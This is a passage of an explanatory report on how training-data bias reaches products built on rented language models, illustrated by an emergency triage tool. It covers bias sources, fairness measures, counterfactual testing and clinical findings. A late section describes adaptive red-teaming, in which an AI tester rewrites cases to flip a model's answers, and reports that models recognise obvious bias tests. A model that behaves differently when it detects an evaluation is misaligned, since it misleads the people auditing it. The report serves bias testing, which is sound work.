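# Reducing Training-Data Bias in Products Built on Third-Party AI Models

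## Where a model's bias comes from and what its customers can change

Training-data bias is a systematic and unjustified difference in how an AI model treats groups of people, learned from its training text. Many companies that sell AI products inherit this bias from a model that another company trained. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) notes that few organisations now build an AI system from start to finish. One company, the provider, trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. Another, the developer, builds a product on that model. One reason for this split, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), is that providers are unlikely to have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt their models to every trade.

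A hospital emergency department might use a tool that briefly summarizes each arriving patient's record for the triage nurse and suggests an urgency level, from 1 for someone who needs life-saving treatment at once to 5 for someone who can wait. The company behind the tool wrote the screens, the link to the hospital's records and the instructions, but it rents the language model.

A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It produces answers by repeating this step. During pretraining, the provider adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. The provider then trains the model further on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive replies.

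The developer reaches the model through an API, an interface that takes text, called the prompt, from the developer's software and returns the model's answer. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested models on emergency triage with a prompt that opened with "You are an expert on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI)". It also included the patient's details and a request for a level from 1 to 5. The software can also send a few settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) queried ten models on medical scenarios and left the temperature at the default of 1.0. At that setting, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

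### How bias gets into the model

The most straightforward way for a model to become biased is to train on skewed text. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched for mentions of 18 diseases in an open collection of web pages, books and papers that imitates the training text of Meta's first Llama model. The collection contains 1.2 trillion words and word pieces. They counted the racial terms within a 100-word window around each mention. Terms for Black people made up 45.70% of the racial terms, though Black people make up 12.05% of the US population. Terms for Hispanic people made up 7.89%, compared with a population share of 18.73%. Some of the excess in terms for Black people may come from "black" used as a colour, and some from writers who mention race only when a patient is not white.

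When asked to invent typical patients, GPT-4 exaggerated the demographic skew for hypertension, lupus and sarcoidosis. How often a group and a condition appear together in the training text cannot fully explain this, because GPT-4 also over-represented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, a pairing that is scarce in the text. Later models show the problem too. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 patient descriptions. The share of at least one race was off by more than 20% for 14 of 18 conditions with o3-mini and 16 of 18 with DeepSeek-R1.

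In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked how language models learn stereotypes. They took pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and measured how much more strongly the words in the stereotyped sentence were associated with each other in the training text. They then checked which sentence the model preferred at successive points in its training. The two measures were unrelated at the start but correlated from about the 2,000th training step onward, while the model was still acquiring basic fluency. In one small model, OLMo 2 1B, the bias score rose most steeply in the first 6.82% of pretraining and then stayed roughly level. The researchers conjecture that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns ordinary English, because both are patterns of words occurring together.

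Training text also contains false claims. Doctors long used formulas for kidney function and lung capacity that adjusted the result for Black patients. Specialists have rejected those adjustments, but older pages still contain them, and pretraining does not sort sources by quality.

Other groups appear too rarely in the data. *A systematic review on the generative AI applications in human medical genetics* reports that over 80% of genome-wide association studies, which search for genetic variants linked to disease, covered people of European ancestry. It also notes that most biomedical language models centre on English. Heart research includes too few women, according to *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*, and doctors underdiagnose heart disease in women.

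That last point is an example of unequal past care, which also affects medical records. Deb and Rodman (2024) write in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain compared with White patients' in every setting. A model that learns from the resulting charts cannot distinguish a patient in less pain from one whose doctor underestimated their pain. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists data collection, coding, care delivery, test ordering and billing as separate sources of bias, whose effects are too entangled to isolate and remove easily. Hospital records are mostly private, so this bias probably enters less through the provider's web text than through data that the developer adds and the record that the tool has to summarise.

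### What the provider's later training does

Training after pretraining suppresses some of this bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. When they asked directly whether "black" went with guilt, weapons or negative words, agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.13%. When they instead had the model pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the share of pairings that put "black" with the bad word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be chance. Experiments on a smaller version suggested that the trained model tended to process the two words as colours, and so did not apply any caution it had learned about race. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the figure dropped to 38.5%. Patient records contain names, so the rise to 91.4% is weak evidence about triage. It is better evidence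 that a model can appear unprejudiced when asked directly and still show bias in an indirect test. Jia and colleagues found the same gap in medicine. All ten models they tested had stereotyped associations, and stronger associations went with more stereotyped choices in decision tasks.

Later training can also add new bias. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 write short life stories of workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. Every training stage after pretraining raised the odds that the worker would be a woman, and the final odds were 3.14 times those of the original version. Stereotypes about which jobs are women's jobs persisted despite this shift. The sample answers used in the first stage after pretraining contained only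 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to account for the shift.

Yahia and colleagues saw much less change. In three families of small models, later training left stereotyped preferences about as strong as before and in the same places inside the model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases: models kept the biases of their pretraining even after further training on each other's instruction data. The results are compatible if later training mainly changes what a model writes in reply to a question and leaves the underlying associations intact. That is a guess, because Sun and colleagues' main comparison used a model about fifty times larger, and the difference in size could also explain the results. Many providers' tools also use a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters,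 and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces skewed values in reward models to their own pretraining.

### What the bias looks like in a product

A model may repeat false claims about groups of people. Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four commercial chatbots nine questions, five times each, for *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023). All four described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people, and one GPT-4 answer put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black patients. Those models are several generations old, but a triage tool that applied the lower lung-function standard could classify a Black patient's poor reading as normal.

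A model can treat identical cases differently without stating anything false. Lee and colleagues took about 200 real emergency cases and made twelve versions of each, changing only the patient's sex and race. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, while o3-mini showed no significant differences. White men came last, or tied for last, in three of the seven models, contrary to the usual disparities in health care. Lee and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of providers' later training, but they could not check because most of the models are proprietary.

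A model can also be less accurate for some groups, and swapping the group label in a record will not reveal this. The triage tool may treat a Black patient and a white patient alike when their records use the same words, yet still misread conditions or ways of speaking that were rare in its training data. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites melanoma detectors that work better on lighter skin and speech recognisers that make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Neither is a language model, but a speech recogniser could easily produce the notes that the triage tool reads.

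Finally, a model's wording can be stereotyped. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of 617 care records from a London council and had several models summarise both. Summaries by Google's Gemma focused more on men's physical and mental health, described it more directly, and understated women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference on any measure. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, an older model, GPT-3.5, wrote that Black male patients had been on a safari trip in South Africa, which was not in their histories. In the triage tool, a summary that understates a patient's needs could lead the nurse to choose a lower urgency even when the model's own urgency score is fair.

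### What the developer controls

Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives with chest pain. The developer's software selects parts of her record, puts its instructions above them, perhaps adds the hospital's guideline and a few similar past cases, and sends everything to the API. The provider's computers run the text through the model's weights, which produce internal signals and then an answer. The software checks the answer and may adjust it, and then the nurse accepts or overrules it.

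| Part of the path | Who controls it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training text and later training | Provider | Nothing directly |
| Weights | Provider | Fine-tune (train further on a smaller set of examples), if the provider sells that service |
| Internal signals | Provider | Nothing through an API |
| Choice of model | Developer | Compare models on its own task |
| Patient's record | Developer, within what the hospital supplies | Remove or rewrite details |
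| Instructions | Developer | Reword them, or ask for fairness or for reasoning |
| Added documents and past cases | Developer | Select and check them |
| Output | Developer | Repeat, correct or block answers |
| Human review | Developer and hospital | Decide who checks what, and with which information |

Two of these rows can change. Providers can withdraw fine-tuning, and a developer can gain access to the internal signals too by switching to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Either way, the developer still cannot access the original training text. Hopkins and colleagues stress that a downstream company may be unable to reverse a choice made upstream, in which case its only remedy is to change suppliers.

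Hiding a person's group from a model takes more than deleting the line marked "race" from a record, because the model can infer the group from proxies such as a name, a college or a manner of speech.

The developer can introduce bias through anything they control, including the wording of a prompt. In the tests by Omiye and colleagues, the false claim about lung capacity appeared only when the question mentioned race. Wording also affected whether Google's Bard answered at all. It responded to a question about how to "estimate" kidney function but not when the question used the word "calculate". Past cases added to a prompt can also introduce errors. Lee and colleagues got their best results on US hospital records by adding 40 similar earlier cases, which raised agreement with the recorded urgency level from 56.8% to 67.8%. Triage nurses had assigned those levels on the spot, and nobody checked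 them later, so part of the gain may come from copying the nurses' mistakes.

The developer can also choose the wrong thing to predict. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, describes a care-management algorithm that estimated patients' needs from the cost of their care and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Software used to check for bias can also be biased. Rickman had to discard a program that scored the tone of texts because it gave different scores to male and female versions of the same record.

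### Where to fix it

Researchers disagree about who should correct bias. Yahia and colleagues argue that if bias forms early in pretraining and later training barely changes it, effective correction has to happen during pretraining. Their experiments show how little is known about doing that. They compared 25 models whose training text differed in sources and filtering, and found much the same overall pattern of bias. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 13 billion weights.

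In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) argue that bias should be remedied in the application. They asked Llama 3 8B for advice about people with typically white or typically Black names, found the internal units that mattered only for the Black names, and switched them off. Within a single context, the gap between the groups almost vanished. But switching off units chosen using financial decisions removed only about 40% of the bias in commercial transactions. Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly a general concept inside the model and partly specific to the situation, and that the company that knows the situation should therefore be legally responsible for the bias. However, the 40% reduction also suggests a shared component that a provider could remove for everyone. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, which an API customer lacks.

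Raman and colleagues doubt that anyone can "debias" a general-purpose model once and for all, because fairness depends on use. For example, a model that cannot produce racist language may be useless to lawyers looking for racist clauses in old property deeds. Raman and colleagues want providers to study how training decisions affect fairness and to disclose who uses their models. They want the companies that deploy those models to test their products in context, before and after release. They add that when a product discriminates, it is often unclear whether the cause is the model, the changes made to it or its misuse, so each company can blame the other. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also describes the sources and effects of these biases as poorly understood. The triage tool's developer therefore cannot wait for agreement on the cause. It can act on the first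 view only by buying a different model, and it would have to test the finished tool to find out whether that helped.

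## How to define and measure bias in the finished product

Before the triage tool's developer can test for bias, it has to decide which differences in how the tool handles patients count as bias. Many are medically justified, and a tool that ignored age and sex would put some patients in danger. Lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman may be an ectopic pregnancy, an emergency that a man cannot have. Chest pain is more likely to mean a heart attack at 74 than at 24.

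### Which differences are defensible

Race is harder, because medicine built it into formulas for decades and is now removing it. Laboratories use a blood test to calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function in which a lower number means worse function. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, explains that the older equations contained a race term that artificially raised the figure for people of African descent. A Black patient's kidneys therefore looked healthier than those of a white patient with the same blood test result. The 2021 version of the equation dropped the race term. International guidelines from 2024, quoted in Pharmacy Times (2026), state that race "should not be included as a covariate in an eGFR equation". Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight clinical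 algorithms that have lost their race adjustment since 2020.

Experts still disagree about whether equations for predicting normal lung function should adjust for race. In 2023 the European and American societies for lung medicine endorsed equations that average across racial groups instead of setting a separate standard for each. The review *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites an estimate that the change helps doctors recognise lung disease earlier in Black people, but also reports warnings that dropping race, a strong predictor, could widen disparities. Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that the older equations have a racist history but asks whether medicine is ready to ignore physiological variation related to ancestry. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* found that statistical models of lung function fit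 the data worse without race. But a better fit doesn't settle whether to adjust for race, because if one group has smaller lung volumes partly from breathing dirtier air, a formula that adjusts for race will fit well and also classify the damage as normal.

The developer has to find out which formulas its hospitals use, but it doesn't have to resolve this dispute. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the race-free kidney equation unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch for decisions about medication. Some records will therefore contain an eGFR from the old equation, and a tool that copies it accurately into its summary passes the old adjustment on to the nurse. Changing the patient's race in the record would not reveal this, because the eGFR would stay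 the same.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) suggest a practical way to handle defensible differences. Before testing, they listed which differences a clinician could justify, and in which direction. For a patient with limited English, an earlier follow-up appointment or an extra referral is defensible, but a later appointment is not. Excusing differences in both directions would excuse the disparities the test is meant to find. They allowed no exemption for insurance when the decision concerned urgency or pain relief. They also left age off the list, because hospitals are known both to underrate the urgency of elderly patients' conditions and to escalate care too far at the end of life, and an exemption in either direction would hide one of those harms. These were the researchers' own judgements. A developer would do better to have emergency clinicians write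 the list before anyone sees results.

### Four measures that can disagree

Suppose the developer counts levels 1 and 2 as "urgent". Let D = 1 when the tool marks a patient urgent, Y = 1 when the patient really needs urgent care, and G stand for the patient's group, a or b. Four measures are in common use:

- Flip rate: the number of cases where D changes when only G changes, divided by the number of cases.
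- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b). The tool marks the same share of each group urgent.
- Equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b). Among patients who really are urgent, the tool catches the same share of each group.
- Subgroup accuracy: P(D = Y | G = a), the share of correct answers in one group, which the developer then compares with the share in the other.

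The vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the tool marks a patient urgent among patients in group a. The table applies the last three measures to three imaginary tools, each used on 100 patients from each of two groups.

| Tool and group | Really urgent | Marked urgent | Urgent patients caught | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, white patients | 30 | 30 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 94% |
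| Tool A, Black patients | 30 | 30 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 76% |
| Tool B, patients over 65 | 50 | 50 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 100% |
| Tool B, patients under 65 | 20 | 20 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 100% |
| Tool C, men | 20 | 30 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 90% |
| Tool C, women | 20 | 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 90% |

Tool A satisfies demographic parity but is dangerous for Black patients, because it misses 12 of the 30 who need help at once and marks as urgent 12 others who don't. Its flip rate could be zero if the tool misreads the wording of those patients' records but ignores the race label. Tool B makes no mistakes but fails demographic parity, because older patients in this example are more often seriously ill. Tool C is equally accurate for men and women, but its errors are all false alarms for men and all missed emergencies for women.

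A tool can also fail on flip rate alone. If changing "man" to "woman" in 100 cases moves ten up to urgent and ten others down from urgent, the flip rate is 20%, but the share of patients marked urgent is the same for both sexes.

For triage, equal opportunity probably matters most, because the worst error is to leave a very sick person in the waiting room. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because the developer needs to know which patients were really urgent. Hospital records usually contain only the level the nurse assigned, so a tool that copies nurses' mistakes will look accurate when judged against those records. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that published decision rules share this weakness, because they come from the same care system. The developer could compare the tool's answers with later outcomes, such as whether the patient needed intensive care, or ask several clinicians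 to judge a sample of cases without seeing the patient's group.

Researchers often use flip rates because measuring them doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But flip rates detect only a direct response to the detail that was changed, so a developer needs to test swapped versions of the same case and also measure accuracy on real cases from each group.

### Building a counterfactual test

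A counterfactual test runs the same case twice with only the person's group changed. Borderline cases are the most informative, because a patient in cardiac arrest will get triage level 1 whatever the record says about race. Bellibatlu and colleagues invented 16 patients and wrote most of them to be clear-cut, intermediate or borderline. They ran each case ten times on their main model and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer every time. However, a set made up only of borderline cases would exaggerate how often the problem affects real patients, so the developer should add an ordinary sample of records.

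The two versions should differ only in the group. An early design by Bellibatlu and colleagues added the words "with limited English proficiency" to some patients and nothing to the others, so any effect of language could not be separated from the effect of longer text. They fixed this by giving every patient a language entry, either "full English" or "limited English". They also added control versions that changed something irrelevant, such as eye colour or an invented nationality. If eye colour changes the answer as often as race does, the model is probably reacting to any change in the text.

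The next steps are to list the defensible differences and then choose how to convey the group. The simplest way is a label, such as "Black woman", but bias is least likely to show when the group is labelled, as Sun and colleagues found with direct questions. Names are less conspicuous, but any single name also suggests a social class, an age or a region. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore advise using several names for each group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes, and attached every name to every case.

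Attaching every name to every case makes it harder to mistake differences between cases for bias, an easy mistake that Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made. In a side experiment on the wording of instructions, they ran only part of their set of job applications, and rewording seemed to reverse the gap between Black and white applicants, with a shift of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the names from the two groups were attached to different applications. When the researchers compared the groups on matching applications, the shift shrank to 0.01.

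The developer should then test the whole product, including the step that selects parts of the record, the full instructions, any added guidelines and the code that processes the answer. Most published tests use only a bare model. Bellibatlu and colleagues say theirs did too, with no document search, safety filter or check on orders. In hiring tests, bias that was absent with a simple prompt came back when researchers added realistic details about the employer.

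The developer should also test the model at the settings the product uses. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely word. If changing the patient's race moves the probability of "urgent" from 0.49 to 0.51, a test at temperature 0 will show a flip every time, although patients would hardly notice a difference if the product samples its answers. A move from 0.60 to 0.90 would affect those patients far more, but the same test would show no change.

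Finally, the developer should run each version several times, with all the runs in random order, and record the date and time of each run, because providers can update a model without changing its name in the API. If all the "white" versions ran on Monday and all the "Black" versions on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like racial bias.

It also helps to check that the test can detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to their triage results. Their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 at 0.48. It estimated a disparity of 0.10 at 0.08, but with a margin of error that included zero. A developer who runs the same check will learn what size of bias the test could miss.

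### How often a tool disagrees with itself

Bellibatlu and colleagues use the term "instability floor" for how often a model's answer changes when the input stays the same. They ran a model ten times on each of their 16 cases, with an identical description of the patient each time. In each run, the model worked through the case in stages, from triage to tests, treatment and paperwork. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and comparing each pair on six decisions gave 4,320 comparisons across the 16 cases. The two runs disagreed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

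How often runs gave different answers depended heavily on the decision. They differed in 2.2% of pairs on moving the patient to intensive care and in 17.9% on advising caution with controlled drugs. The model had no criteria for the second decision, so part of the disagreement may come from a vague question. The same could happen in a triage tool that asked whether a patient was "high risk" without defining the term.

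Across six models from five vendors, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Model size did not predict the floor. The two smallest models of known size, with 4 and 3.8 billion weights, were at opposite ends of the range. We can't tell from this comparison what makes a model stable, because it covers only six models and they ran at different default settings. But the floors vary too much for a developer to rely on one measured in another study.

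Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent but may not remove all the variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four models on their own computer at temperature 0. Three stopped giving different answers to the same input, and the fourth's rate of inconsistent answers fell to 2.7%. Another model, accessed through a company's API, still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of pairs at that setting. Providers process many customers' requests together, and tiny rounding differences that depend on the other requests can change a close decision.

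A small pilot shows how easily a team could mistake this noise for bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four cases once each with different patient descriptions and compared six decisions per case with those for a reference patient. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, altered 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the reference description word for word altered 5 of 24. The pilot was also flawed because the prompt for the treatment step was worded differently for the reference patient, and four cases were too few to prove or rule out bias.

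### Why a flip count can miss a real effect

Bellibatlu and colleagues show mathematically that a tool can be unfair even when its flip rate is no higher than the floor.

Take one patient whose record exists in two versions, one describing a man and the other a woman. Let p be the probability that the tool marks the man urgent and q the probability that it marks the woman urgent. Each version runs once. The answers differ if the man is urgent and the woman isn't, or the reverse:

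expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

If the man's version runs twice, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the floor for the man. The floor for the woman is 2q(1 − q). The average of the two is:

average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the average floor from the expected flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². Therefore:

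expected flip rate = average floor + (q − p)²

The patient's sex changes the probability by q − p, but it adds only the square of that difference to the flip rate. A shift of 0.10 in the probability therefore adds just 0.01.

Suppose the tool marks the man urgent with probability 0.50 and the woman with probability 0.60. Their floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. Adding the squared effect of 0.01 gives an expected flip rate of 0.50, the same as the man's floor. A developer who measured the floor only on male patients would therefore see no excess, although women are ten percentage points more likely to be marked urgent. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, the expected flip rate is 0.46, which is even lower than the man's floor of 0.48.

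If sex made no difference, flips would be equally common in both directions. But in the first example, the woman is rated urgent and the man isn't in 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of cases, and the opposite happens in 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%.

The exact McNemar test uses this fact. It ignores the cases where both versions got the same answer and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With 200 cases like this one, the expected split is 60 flips against 40. The probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 400 cases and the same bias, the expected split is 120 against 80, and the probability falls to about 0.006. Actual results would vary around these splits, so a developer who tested 200 cases could easily miss the bias.

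Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on their main model's answers, where the probability of a "yes" was far from 50% in most cases. They raised that probability by 0.10 in every case and ran each version once. The McNemar test detected the change in 15% of simulations with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When there was no effect, it falsely detected one in fewer than 3% of simulations.

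The test can miss biases that run in opposite directions across cases. In simulations that raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected an effect only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. A triage tool might underrate the urgency of women's chest pain and overrate the urgency of their headaches, and the two errors would cancel out. The developer can look for this by testing each type of complaint separately, provided it has enough cases of each. To find out whether the tool treats one patient differently, the developer has to run both versions of that patient's record many times and compare the proportions.

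The number of cases a test needs depends partly on the decision being tested. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how many cases would produce 25 flips, on average, if group made no difference. Their overall floor of 8.7% implied 289 cases. Caution with controlled drugs needed 140, and intensive care needed 1,125 because that decision rarely changed. A developer that based its test on the overall figure would learn very little about intensive care. Twenty-five flips is also only a convenient target, and the number of cases needed depends on the smallest bias the developer wants to detect.

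They recommend reporting the flip rate for each decision separately, alongside the floor for both versions, a test of direction, and the exact settings. Running one version of their 16 cases ten times took 800 model calls, because each case involved five calls per run. A triage tool that makes one call per patient would need 160, which is too few to justify skipping this step because of cost.

### How the wording of the test changes the result

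Even a large test with repeated runs can mislead if it signals the patient's group in only one way. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for advice about health, salaries or the law, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. The researchers signalled the user's race through a label, a first name, African American dialect or an earlier conversation with a user of that race.

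The researchers tested three models on three topics. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues produced opposite results for which race the model favoured, by more than chance would explain. The same was true of gender. The researchers then took the direction that most cues showed as a reference and measured how often a single cue produced the opposite result. This happened in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority direction isn't necessarily correct, so these figures measure disagreement between tests, not how often a test is wrong.

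One reason for the disagreement is that models often fail to detect the cue. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, 8.6% to 35.6% from names (depending on the list used), 9.7% from dialect, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. A test that uses only names may therefore find no bias because the model often doesn't infer race from them.

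A model can also treat dialect speakers differently without recognizing their race. OLMo 2 7B, one of the smaller models, never guessed that a dialect speaker was Black, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three. It was responding to the language itself. Patients get worse advice whatever the reason, but the reason matters a great deal to a developer because deleting race from the record would not fix this problem.

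These were short questions from members of the public, whereas triage records are longer and mostly in clinicians' words. The developer should test the cues that will appear in the product's actual inputs. If the tool reads typed notes with a name and a race field, the developer should test names and race labels. If it also reads transcripts of what patients said, the test should include dialect as well. Each cue needs its own result, because an average across cues could hide a gap for dialect.

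The form of the answer may also affect bias, although the evidence conflicts. A triage tool, for example, can rate patients one at a time or rank everyone in the waiting room. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated requests one by one, they favoured people with names typical of ethnic minorities. When they ranked several requests side by side, they put some minority groups lower.

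Lukk also compared obvious tests with disguised ones. In an obvious test, the requests were identical except for the name, and the models mostly split $10,000 equally among them. In a disguised test, the requests also told different stories, balanced across the whole set so that no group had better ones. The racial gap rose from $36 in the obvious tests to $121 in the disguised ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They fixed their main analysis in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference once they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale, about half the advantage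 that Lukk found.

The result is less reassuring for triage than for hiring. The researchers could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest in Lukk's study for hiring, but their triage measurements were too imprecise to do so. They used only 12 basic triage cases, conveyed race and sex by name alone, and let the models declare ties. Perhaps a reversal appears only when a model must rank identical candidates, or perhaps something about appeals for charity causes it. When the researchers reran Lukk's own requests on their models, both effects were in the original direction, but neither was distinguishable from chance.

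List position had the clearest effect on the rankings. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any measured demographic difference. If a triage tool ranks patients from a list sorted alphabetically or by time of arrival, their position in that list could accidentally favour some groups over others. The developer should test the format that the product uses and shuffle the order of patients.

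Vohra and Ravikiran also confirmed that obvious bias tests are weak. The models always returned a tie when candidates differed only in name. They did the same when candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties reflect the otherwise identical content and don't prove that the models are unbiased. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with only 2% for disguised requests. A ranking test therefore needs patients with realistic, varied complaints, balanced across groups.

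### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A developer that runs the same set of cases before every release will gradually tune the product to pass them. Adaptive testing, or red-teaming, avoids this because the tester, often another AI model, changes the cases based on the product's previous answers.

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models, most from 2025, changed their answers when a patient was described differently or the patient's words were rewritten. They used 415 multiple-choice questions about patients, covering topics such as triage and treatment. Each model first answered the original question five times, and the majority answer became the reference. An AI tester then used that answer to choose a description likely to change it, such as "Black patient", "unhoused patient" or "very high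 income patient". Adding the description changed the majority answer in 24.0% of cases. Rewriting the patient's words in another dialect, language or style changed it in 23.9%, and changing their emotional tone did so in 24.1%.

The study's summary gives a much higher figure, 81%, for its fairness tests. That figure comes from a different kind of change, in which the tester added a sentence that, for example, gave a senior doctor's opinion or mentioned a recent similar case. This is a serious weakness in a medical tool, but it isn't bias against a group of people.

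The 24.0% counts any change of answer, whether or not it harmed the patient. Some changes may be defensible, since a doctor may reasonably plan different aftercare for someone with no home to return to. The figure is also probably higher than a random choice of descriptions would give, because the tester picked the description that seemed most likely to change the answer to each question. It indicates how often a determined tester can find a problem, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many of its patients would be affected.

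Pan and colleagues directly measured the gap between fixed and adaptive tests only for medical accuracy. The models scored a median of 86% on a standard set of exam questions. The tester then altered questions the models had answered correctly, and within five rounds a median of 94% of those answers became wrong. Several of the alterations changed which answer was right, for example by asking which treatment was *not* suitable, so the new questions were harder as well as unfamiliar. It is reasonable to expect that fixed bias tests miss problems too, especially as models recognise the obvious tests, but the size of that gap is unknown.

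A fixed set of cases lets the developer compare two models or two versions of a prompt on equal terms, while an adaptive search finds kinds of patient that nobody thought to include. Because the search continues until an answer changes, it will also turn up some answers that change only because the model is unstable. The developer should therefore rerun both versions of each case many times before treating the difference as bias. Cases where the difference persists can go into the fixed set, along with new cases of the same type that the developer doesn't use while adjusting the product.

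## What tests of clinical uses have found, and how much the choice of model matters

Researchers disagree about how biased language models are on clinical tasks before any bias correction. Some find large differences in the models' answers for patients who differ only in how the record describes them, and others find almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from which groups they tested and which decisions they asked the models to make.

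### Large differences in recommended care

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 AI-generated emergency cases, and two doctors checked 200 of the cases. Each case came in 24 versions. One gave no information about the patient's background, and the other 23 each added a description such as Black, transgender, high-income or unhoused. The models answered four questions about every version: how urgent the case was, which tests to run, where to treat the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

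In a larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the team tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, with 32 versions of each. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ than for the same patients with no demographic description. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the cases justified. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients.

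The 2024 version breaks the results down by question, and mental health assessments showed by far the largest differences. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for an unhoused patient than for the same patient with no description. Differences in urgency were much smaller. Averaged over the models, describing a patient as Black raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than 20 extra patients marked urgent in every 1,000.

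Black and unhoused patients therefore tended to get more care, whereas hospitals have usually given them less. Extra care can still do harm. Invasive procedures carry risks, and a doctor who reads that a patient with stomach pain needs a psychiatric assessment may not search as hard for a physical cause.

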